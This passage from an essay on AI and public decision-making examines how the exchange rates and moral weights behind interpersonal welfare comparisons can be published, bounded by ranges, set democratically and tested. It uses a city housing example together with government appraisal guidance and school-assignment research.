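where n is the number of stakeholders and u_min is the lowest utility. With the city's original numbers and Δ between 2 and 8, X scores 12 and Y scores 8 + Δ, so Y wins when Δ is above 4. Chen and Hooker suggest that Δ may be easier to interpret than the setting of a better-known alternative. But a gap of 4 units between two groups means nothing until someone has put both groups on one scale.

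The paper publishes the utilities for its loan example. An applicant who would repay gets 0.75 if approved, and one who would default gets 0. For refusals, the paper's formula gives 0.5 to applicants who would have repaid and 0.25 to those who would have defaulted, but its list of the four outcomes swaps these two values. Readers could not have found this mismatch if the numbers had appeared only in the code.

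### An entry for the housing programmes

A specification can state the comparability assumption in its own entry. The entry below is for the city. Its reference situations are living in a sound, dry home and living on the street, as in the example of Adler's deliberator.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the numbers measure | How strongly tenants prefer each programme, from interviews about lotteries |
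| Whose preferences count | Current tenants in groups A and B, who gave nearly identical answers within each group |
| Zero point | No programme (Z) |
| Unit | A tenth of the distance from Z to X for group A, and a sixth of the distance from Z to Y for group B |
| Exchange rate k | 2 |
| Grounds for k | The committee judges that moving from the street to a dry home does a tenant in either group equal good. Interviews put these situations 40 units apart on A's scale and 20 on B's |
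| Moral weight w of group B, with A's set at 1 | 1 |
| Grounds for w | The committee believes that equal gains should count equally |
| Who decided | The housing committee chose the reference situations and w, and the designer calculated k |
| What would change k | New interviews, or evidence that a dry home does one group less good |
| What would change w | A new decision by the committee about what the city owes each group |
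| Result | Y, by 16 to 14. X would win if w times k were below 1.5 |

A tenant in group A who wanted X could use this entry to work out what she has to dispute. She could ask to see the interviews behind the figures of 40 and 20, since careful people with different values could still check those figures. She could also argue that many of B's tenants work away from home and gain less from a dry flat, or ask the committee to reconsider w. From the last line, she could see how much the numbers would have to change to alter the result.

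A specification that promised only a "fair" allocation would give her much less information. In *What is the General Welfare?* (2025), the economist Charles Manski criticises a 2023 report from the US National Academies for this kind of vagueness. The report called for a fair and just transition away from carbon, but it didn't define those terms formally or explain what to do if aims such as equity and employment conflicted.

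If the city trained an assistant on tenants' choices, there would be no setting for k to publish, so the entry would have to describe the features of the training that take k's place. It might record that group A supplied 60 per cent of the labellers, that the developer pooled everyone's choices, and that X and Y would have tied if the groups had supplied equal numbers. If the developer instead fitted a utility function to each tenant and added the functions up, the entry should state that this treats all tenants as equally consistent in their answers.

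### When a range is better than a number

A k of 2 looks more precise than is justified. Another committee member might propose good health and a month in hospital as the reference situations. If interviews put these 30 units apart on A's scale and 25 on B's, k is 1.2 and X wins. Unless the committee has a good reason to prefer one pair of situations, publishing a range that includes both values of k would be more honest.

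Sen's approach, known as partial comparability, can use such a range because it ranks two options only when every rate in the range agrees. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops a similar model. With equal moral weights, Y ranks at least as high as X if

4 + 6k ≥ 10 + 2k for every k in the range.

Y's total minus X's is 4k − 6, which rises with k, so the designer only needs to check the two ends of the range.

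| Range for k | Y's total minus X's | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.4 | −2 to −0.4 | X above Y |
| 1.6 to 3 | 0.4 to 6 | Y above X |
| 1 to 2 | −2 to 2 | None |

Pivato explains that Sen described a family of rankings between two extremes. If every positive k is admissible, one option ranks above another only when nobody loses. If only one k is admissible, options are ranked by the ordinary utilitarian sum. Narrowing the range of admissible k adds rankings but never reverses one. The city could therefore publish a wide range now and later choose a narrower one within it without overturning any ranking it had already relied on.

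A range for k that leaves the order of X and Y open may still settle other comparisons. X and Y both beat Z at every positive k. Suppose a compromise, programme V, would give group A 8 and group B 4. V beats X when k is above 1 and beats Y when k is below 2. Between 1 and 2 it is therefore better than both, and at each endpoint it ties with one and beats the other. The city can choose V without knowing k any more precisely.

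Comparisons with a third group can also narrow the range. Suppose one of group C's units is worth between 2 and 3 of B's, and between 2 and 2.8 of A's. Then one of B's units is worth at most 2.8 ÷ 2 = 1.4 of A's. If the original range for k was 1 to 2, it shrinks to 1 to 1.4, and X wins. Pivato describes work by Baucells and Shapley in which conversion rates between three people must fit together in a similar way. The designer can use this requirement to check whether the committee's ranges for different pairs of groups are consistent.

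Pivato's model works whether the range exists because the true comparison is unknown or because close cases have no true comparison, but the entry should specify which the committee means. If the true comparison is unknown, the entry should also describe what research might narrow the range. Otherwise, the city may need another way to choose.

When the range gives no ranking, the result of an automatic tie-breaker can depend on whose unit the designer uses, which is the kind of choice the range was supposed to leave open. For example, the system could choose the programme with the smaller possible loss. For k between 1 and 2, X and Y tie when measured in A's units, because choosing either could lose up to 2 units compared with the other. Measured in B's units, choosing Y could still lose 2, but choosing X could lose only 1, so the system would pick X.

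The specification should therefore state who decides if the range gives no ranking, the deadline for that decision, and what the software does in the meantime. Otherwise, software that must return one programme may pick whichever comes first in its list.

### Published weights in government

Public bodies can work with explicit comparisons between people, as they do in cost–benefit analysis, which usually counts a pound equally for everyone. Manski argues that economists have used this and other methods to avoid stating how they weigh one person's welfare against another's. He discusses a review by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who defend cost–benefit analysis but acknowledge that this kind of reasoning can favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one.

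Distributional weights replace the equal pound with a stated rate. A common formula is

weight = (median income / income)^η,

where η is the elasticity of marginal utility, a measure of how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If η is 1.3, a pound counts for 2^1.3, or about 2.5, in a household on half the median income and for about 0.4 in a household on twice the median. If η is 1, the same percentage rise in income does everyone equal good.

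HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* lists estimates of η of 1.3 (Layard and colleagues, 2008) and 1.5 (Groom and Maddison, 2018), but assumes 1.0, the figure the UK government used in 2003. It uses η to compare people at different times, since later generations may be richer. A government that used 1.3 to compare households today and 1.0 to compare generations would need to explain the difference.

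These estimates are close together, but the choice between them can still determine whose home gets repaired. In the earlier example, one tenant earns £6,000 a month and would pay £600 for a dry flat, and the other earns £1,500 and would pay £100. Because the first tenant earns four times as much, a pound to the second counts for 4^η times as much as a pound to the first.

| η | The poorer tenant's £100, in the richer tenant's pounds | Whose damp counts for more |
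|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | £400 | The richer tenant's |
| 1.3 | £606 | The poorer tenant's |
| 1.5 | £800 | The poorer tenant's |

If officials accept the whole range from 1.0 to 1.5, they can't rank the two repairs. An official who knew about the tenants beforehand could choose η to get the answer she wanted. Manski warns that economists sometimes choose a welfare function because it supports a policy they already favour. Publishing one weight for many future decisions makes this harder. The city could get the same protection by choosing its reference situations before the designer calculates which programme ranks higher.

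The formula also treats two people with equal incomes as gaining equally from a pound, even if one has to spend most of her income on care. Like the city's entry, the guidance should state how much of a weight of 2.5 reflects the size of a poorer household's gain and how much reflects the moral weight given to that gain.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is the UK government's current guidance on appraising spending proposals. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, this edition encourages officials more strongly than before to look at how a project affects different groups and to use distributional weights where relevant. The Treasury has since published a separate review of the discount rate.

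The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for using such weights and considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, a better bus route might raise rents, passing some of the benefit from passengers to landlords. A weight based on the passengers' incomes would then count a landlord's gain as if it had gone to someone poorer. The department's *Distributional incidence research* recommends that weights affect only the appraisal, not the modelling. An AI system could follow the same rule by predicting each programme's effects before applying any weights, so that people who disagree about the weights can still use the predictions.

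In the United States, the White House budget office issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, in November 2023. The new version allowed agencies to use income-based weights. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the office took public comments on a draft and published its responses. The office rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Publishing a weight lets people see when it changes, though it doesn't stop a new government from changing it.

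### Behaviour documents for AI assistants

AI companies also publish documents about how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for this, and describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An assistant gets requests its developers never foresaw, so a document like this can't assign a utility to every outcome, but it can specify how large a harm to one person would outweigh a benefit to others.

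Suppose 100 people ask an assistant how to open a locked meter cupboard. Ninety-nine want to stop a leak and one wants to cut off a neighbour's electricity. If we count everyone equally and add up gains and losses, the assistant should answer as long as the neighbour loses less than 99 times what each honest user gains. An instruction to "weigh benefits against harms" doesn't settle whether the loss is below that limit. The assistant would still act on some ratio between the neighbour's loss and an honest user's gain, which it might have picked up from labellers who never considered the question.

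The document's writers may only be able to say that the neighbour loses between 50 and 200 times what an honest user gains, in which case the sum doesn't settle whether to answer. The city could refer such a case to its committee, but an assistant usually has to reply within seconds, so the document needs a default for cases inside the range. The assistant could give the landlord's emergency number, which would help most people with a leak without helping anyone cut off a neighbour's power.

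## What stating the assumption cannot achieve

A tenant in group A can use the city's entry to challenge its k of 2, but she may still lose her repairs because of something the entry omits, or because the committee made a bad choice and published it.

### What the entry leaves out

The entry covers the current tenants of two groups, their preferences and three programmes. The committee could also have counted families on the waiting list, measured health or asked for a fourth programme. It could add these choices to the entry, but they depend on other choices, such as who appointed the committee, so the list would never be complete.

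Even a full set of welfare comparisons between people doesn't settle whom to help. If everyone agreed on one scale of welfare and a city had a single flat to offer, the city would still need a principle for deciding who gets it. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three principles that institutions use.

| Household | Welfare without the flat | Welfare with the flat | Gain |
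|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 8 | 10 | 2 |

P gets the flat if the city gives priority to the greatest need, as most homelessness services in the United States do. Q gets it if the city looks for the greatest gain, as doctors do when they sort the wounded in a war. R gets it if the city wants the best final result, as some selective schools do when they choose pupils who are already gifted.

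An incomplete entry can still help the designer see which omissions matter. With k at 2, Y leads X by 2 of A's units, so leaving out the waiting list changes the winner only if the families on it prefer X to Y by more than 2 units in total. Z is 16 units behind Y, so few omissions could make it the best choice.

The designer can only check omissions that somebody has thought of. Programme V, the compromise, beats both X and Y when k is a little below 2, but adjusting the numbers for X, Y and Z would not have revealed it. The city can reduce this risk by letting tenants propose options before the committee decides. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, would start even earlier, by asking the people affected whether to build an AI system for the purpose at all, but they leave open who those people are.

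### Who may set k

The committee could publish a k of 0.5 and justify it by saying that group B's tenants are used to damp. That would be a bad reason even if everyone could read it. Publication helps the tenants only if they can challenge the number and somebody has to answer them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and welfare floors in their method "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They add that anyone who recruits labellers already has this power. Their method makes the consequences easier to see and dispute, but they don't address who should set the weights and floors.

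Bachmann and colleagues want public input at many stages, including choosing the training data, labelling it, setting the training objective and deciding whether to release the system. Some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage. The paper proposes setting those weights democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. For numerical thresholds, it suggests procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or strategic proposals.

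Suppose five committee members propose 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 2 and 10 for k. The mean is about 3.1, which favours Y, but the median is 1.4, which favours X. The member who proposed 10 couldn't change the median by proposing 100 instead. If all the tenants voted on k, however, those in group A who wanted their own repairs would propose values below 1.5, and those in group B would propose values above it. The median would then depend on which group was larger, so the vote on k would in effect be a vote between X and Y.

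Voting is also better suited to w than to k. Tenants can decide together how much priority the city owes a neglected group, and the decision has authority because they made it. But if they vote that damp does no harm to group B's children, hospital records can prove them wrong. An elected council needs evidence about k as much as an appointed committee does. Bachmann and colleagues accept that democratic control doesn't guarantee good results, but they consider it necessary for meaningful control. Democratic control at least gives a tenant who loses under a badly chosen k a way to reopen the question.

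### Numbers that pass for measurements

An official who reads "Y by 16 to 14" in a summary may never learn that the 16 depends on the committee's view of what a dry home is worth. Das warns that a "veneer of objectivity" can hide biases. He suggests that predictions, such as a person's chance of staying housed, may be closer to what matters than current vulnerability scores. Someone would still have to choose staying housed as the measure of welfare.

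A precise score can also suggest a difference in value where there is none. In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen imagine a company that uses software to rank applicants for a job as an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist with experience in industry. The software gives Alex 0.90 and Bill 0.89, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper.

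Neither Alex nor Connie seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, one more paper would make Alex the better candidate, and that seems wrong too. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that such candidates are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Hsieh proposes instead that some values come in clumps, like grades for essays, so all the candidates in the top clump are equal despite their different scores. Others insist that one candidate must be better or the two must be equal, and that people don't know which. If Chang or Hsieh is right, a ranking to two decimal places has what Sahlgren and Laitinen call "quasi-precision". X and Y might likewise be on a par although their totals differ by 2.

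Withholding the number would only make it harder for the tenants to show that it was wrong. Besides publishing a range for k, the city could begin its summary by reporting that Y is better if one of B's units is worth more than 1.5 of A's. That threshold can be calculated from the interviews alone, whereas the 2 also depends on the committee's view of dry homes.

### Checking the model against the document

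Simple software multiplies by whatever k the city enters, but a trained model has no such setting and may not follow the weights in its specification. The guarantees that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove apply only to an approximation if training changes how the model represents answers or if the chosen features miss something people care about.

A model that picks answers at random, with probabilities based on their scores, also departs from the stated weights when two answers nearly tie. Suppose the weights put Y ahead of X by 0.02, and the developer multiplies all scores by 100 to make the model more decisive. The model then recommends Y with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent, and X otherwise. With a lead of 0.1, it would recommend X only about once in 22,000 answers. Mistakes in near ties do little harm in total, but the tenants who miss out on repairs can still lose a great deal.

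The city can test an assistant by keeping A's loss at 6 units and varying B's gain. With k at 2 and equal moral weights, the assistant should switch to Y once B gains more than 3 of B's own units. If it switches at 4, it is behaving as if w times k were 1.5. The tester should also reword the cases and change the order of the programmes. If the assistant departs from the stated weights in 5 per cent of cases, 20 randomly chosen tests have a 36 per cent chance of missing the problem, and 100 tests have less than a 1 per cent chance. These figures apply to real use only if the tests resemble real requests.

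Bachmann and colleagues suggest tests that don't require an exchange rate. A tester can run a system with and without one group's stated preferences, and count how often stating them gives the group an answer it likes less. She can also compare the system's usual answer with the one it gives when it ignores everybody's preferences. If every group prefers the answer that ignores them, something has gone wrong. Bachmann and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the test cases, and that a system that ignores everyone would pass a test of equal treatment.

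Even a model that follows its specification may not have the effects the city expects, because officials and tenants respond to it. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a trade-off between the values they stand for. Suppose a complex model correctly identifies damp flats 90 per cent of the time, but inspectors can't tell when it is wrong. A simpler model is right 87 per cent of the time, and inspectors notice and correct a third of its errors, so the city gets the right answer in about 91 per cent of cases. If the simpler model's specification said that the city had given up accuracy for transparency, it would be wrong, because the city's final answers are more accurate with that model. The city should therefore also check what happened to the tenants after the repairs.

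### What people report

In 2011 San Francisco's school district began assigning children to schools with an algorithm that followed families' rankings as closely as the number of places allowed. Parents could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked. The system failed to reduce segregation and left many families dissatisfied, and in 2018 the board voted to redesign it. For *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and studied the district's documents to understand why the system had failed.

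Ranking schools took many parents a lot of time, since it involved touring several schools and searching scattered websites. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools. Parents who had no car, or no time to drive, could consider fewer schools because there weren't enough bus routes. The African American Parent Advisory Council also pointed out that Black students faced racism in racially diverse classrooms. A parent might therefore have ranked an excellent school low because she had no bus to it or feared for her child, but the algorithm treated her ranking as a measure of what the school was worth to her.

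Giving disadvantaged families priority didn't correct this. The district favoured children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi report that schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The parents' council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, which nobody could ask for by ranking existing schools.

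Low expectations can distort reports in the same way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for the point that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Suppose group B's tenants have lived with damp for so long that they rate Y at 3 instead of 6. With k at 2, Y's total falls from 16 to 10, and X wins with 14. The city would have to triple B's moral weight to produce a tie, because the extra weight also raises X's total.

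People who know the rule may exaggerate their ratings, and a published entry lets them work out by how much. Y leads by 2, so if group A's tenants rate Y at 1 instead of 4, X wins by 14 to 13. Das mentions reports that people in Los Angeles gave false information to get a better score for homelessness services. He and two colleagues have studied how a service could use later audits to encourage honest answers. An auditor can check whether someone slept outdoors, but not how bad it was for them.

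These two problems call for opposite corrections. If the designer raises low ratings to allow for low expectations, she also raises those of people who really don't mind the damp. If she lowers high ratings to discourage exaggeration, she penalises the people who suffer most. She can't tell which correction a rating needs without other evidence, such as medical records or an inspection of the flat. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families say how much they value features such as a language programme or a short journey, and discussing the system's priorities in public. They think collecting preferences can still be useful when people have roughly equal power and resources.

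### Agreeing on norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. Their argument begins with a single person. A preference shows that she ranks one option above another but not why, and sometimes her reasons don't produce a ranking. For example, she may have to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She might consider neither option better, without considering them equally good, but a utility function has to give each option a number.

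Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one person's severe illness clearly matters more than another's discomfort in a mask. But they hold that any comparison of welfare between people "stands in need of further normative justification", which utility theory can't provide. They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. The people affected would negotiate these norms, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect to be much easier than agreeing on a way to compare everyone's preferences.

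The tenants might agree, for instance, that the city should repair dangerous ceilings first, then damp bedrooms where children sleep, and then everything else in order of waiting time. Officials could apply this norm without knowing k. The tenants could also accept it for different reasons, one because she cares most about safety, another because she believes in taking turns.

But people have to compare welfare again when they ask whether the agreement is fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two standards of fairness. One is that everybody benefits relative to a fair starting position. The choice of starting position then affects how much each group gets, as it does under Nash's bargaining rule. The other, which they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that nobody could reasonably reject the norm. A tenant without children whose bedroom is damp might reject the norm above. To decide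 whether she is being reasonable, the other tenants have to compare what she loses under it with what a family would lose under a different one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that a system could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, since real negotiations are expensive and can't cover every case. To predict such an agreement, the system has to estimate how much each group would concede. If it learned this from past bargains in which group B's tenants conceded because they feared eviction, it would put them at the same disadvantage again, even though no one had stated an exchange rate.

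Real negotiation does more to answer the worry about comparing people. The tenants decide for themselves what to give up, so nobody has to claim to have measured their welfare. They can also compare a few kinds of burden once, when they agree on the norm, so officials don't need to compare every tenant's utility each time there is money to spend. The tenants still have to make comparisons, but these are coarser, and the tenants are the ones who must live with the results. This advantage depends on how free and fair the negotiation is, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for institutions that make free and fair agreement possible.

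### Interests that should not be traded

Some interests may not belong in a sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a language model that can produce copyrighted stories, even if most users say they would enjoy it, because respecting people means taking their claims of ownership seriously. A tenant could similarly claim a right not to live under a ceiling that is about to fall, no matter how many people would benefit from spending the money elsewhere.

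A designer can represent such a right with lexical priority, under which a lower-priority consideration matters only when the options tie on the higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses this kind of ordering. With a very large weight instead, enough small gains can still override the right. If a safe ceiling counts for 1,000 units, it loses to fresh paint for 1,001 tenants who each gain one unit. Under lexical priority, the safe ceiling wins however many tenants would get fresh paint.

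Every ceiling has some chance of falling, though, and a city that gave safety strict priority would spend its whole budget on reducing tiny risks before it treated any damp. The city therefore needs a threshold, such as a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and choosing one means weighing the remaining risk against other repairs. The right also doesn't determine which of two equally dangerous ceilings to repair if the city can afford only one. Rights remove some trade-offs, but the city still has to decide where they apply and what to do when they conflict.

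Some values are incommensurable, which is a different reason to avoid sums. Sahlgren and Laitinen call two things incommensurable when they have no common measure, though they may still be comparable. Creativity has no unit, but Mozart was clearly more creative than someone who only copies other people's tunes. A harder case is a tenant who has to choose between a safer flat and one near her mother, and can't rank them.

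Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational to a system that learns from her, because she may choose differently on different days. A reward model would treat an even split between her choices as indifference. The designer can use Chang's example of the extra paper to tell indifference from an inability to compare. If a tenant is indifferent between two flats, cutting the rent on one by £5 a month should lead her to choose it. If she still can't decide, the designer should record that she has no ranking and leave the choice to her.

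This solution isn't available when two groups compete for one budget. The city has to choose a programme even if safety and family ties have no common measure. It can still give the tenants its reasons for putting safety or family ties first in this case, which would be more honest than presenting a total that implies a common unit.

### Good evidence about who is worse off

These limits could also become an excuse for ignoring evidence. Suppose groups A and B have the same number of children, but last winter 30 children from group B's buildings went to hospital with asthma, compared with 2 from group A's. An official who wants programme X might dismiss these figures because comparing the two groups' welfare is a value judgment. He would be right that hospital records can't show how much a child's asthma counts against a leaking roof. But the admissions are facts, and giving them no weight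 is also a value judgment that he would have to justify.

Some ways of choosing are worse than others, even when any choice requires values. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis. Das cites an account of how it relied heavily on "social worth", judged largely by economic status. The committee had to make some value judgment to choose between the patients, but their wealth was no evidence of how much they needed the treatment.

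Evidence can settle a dispute when people already agree on the aim. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a proposed change to San Francisco's school assignments that would have given children who lived near a school priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. Robertson and Salehi report that his simulations showed the change would hinder progress towards equal access to education, and the district's policymakers rejected it. Kasman's results couldn't prove that equal access mattered, but the district had pursued that goal for decades and needed to know which rule would serve it.

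The official who prefers X can fairly ask what values lie behind the case for Y. The tenants can ask him the same about X. They can also ask whether he thinks group B would gain less than the committee believes, or thinks its gains should count for less. If he thinks B would gain less, he has to explain the hospital admissions.
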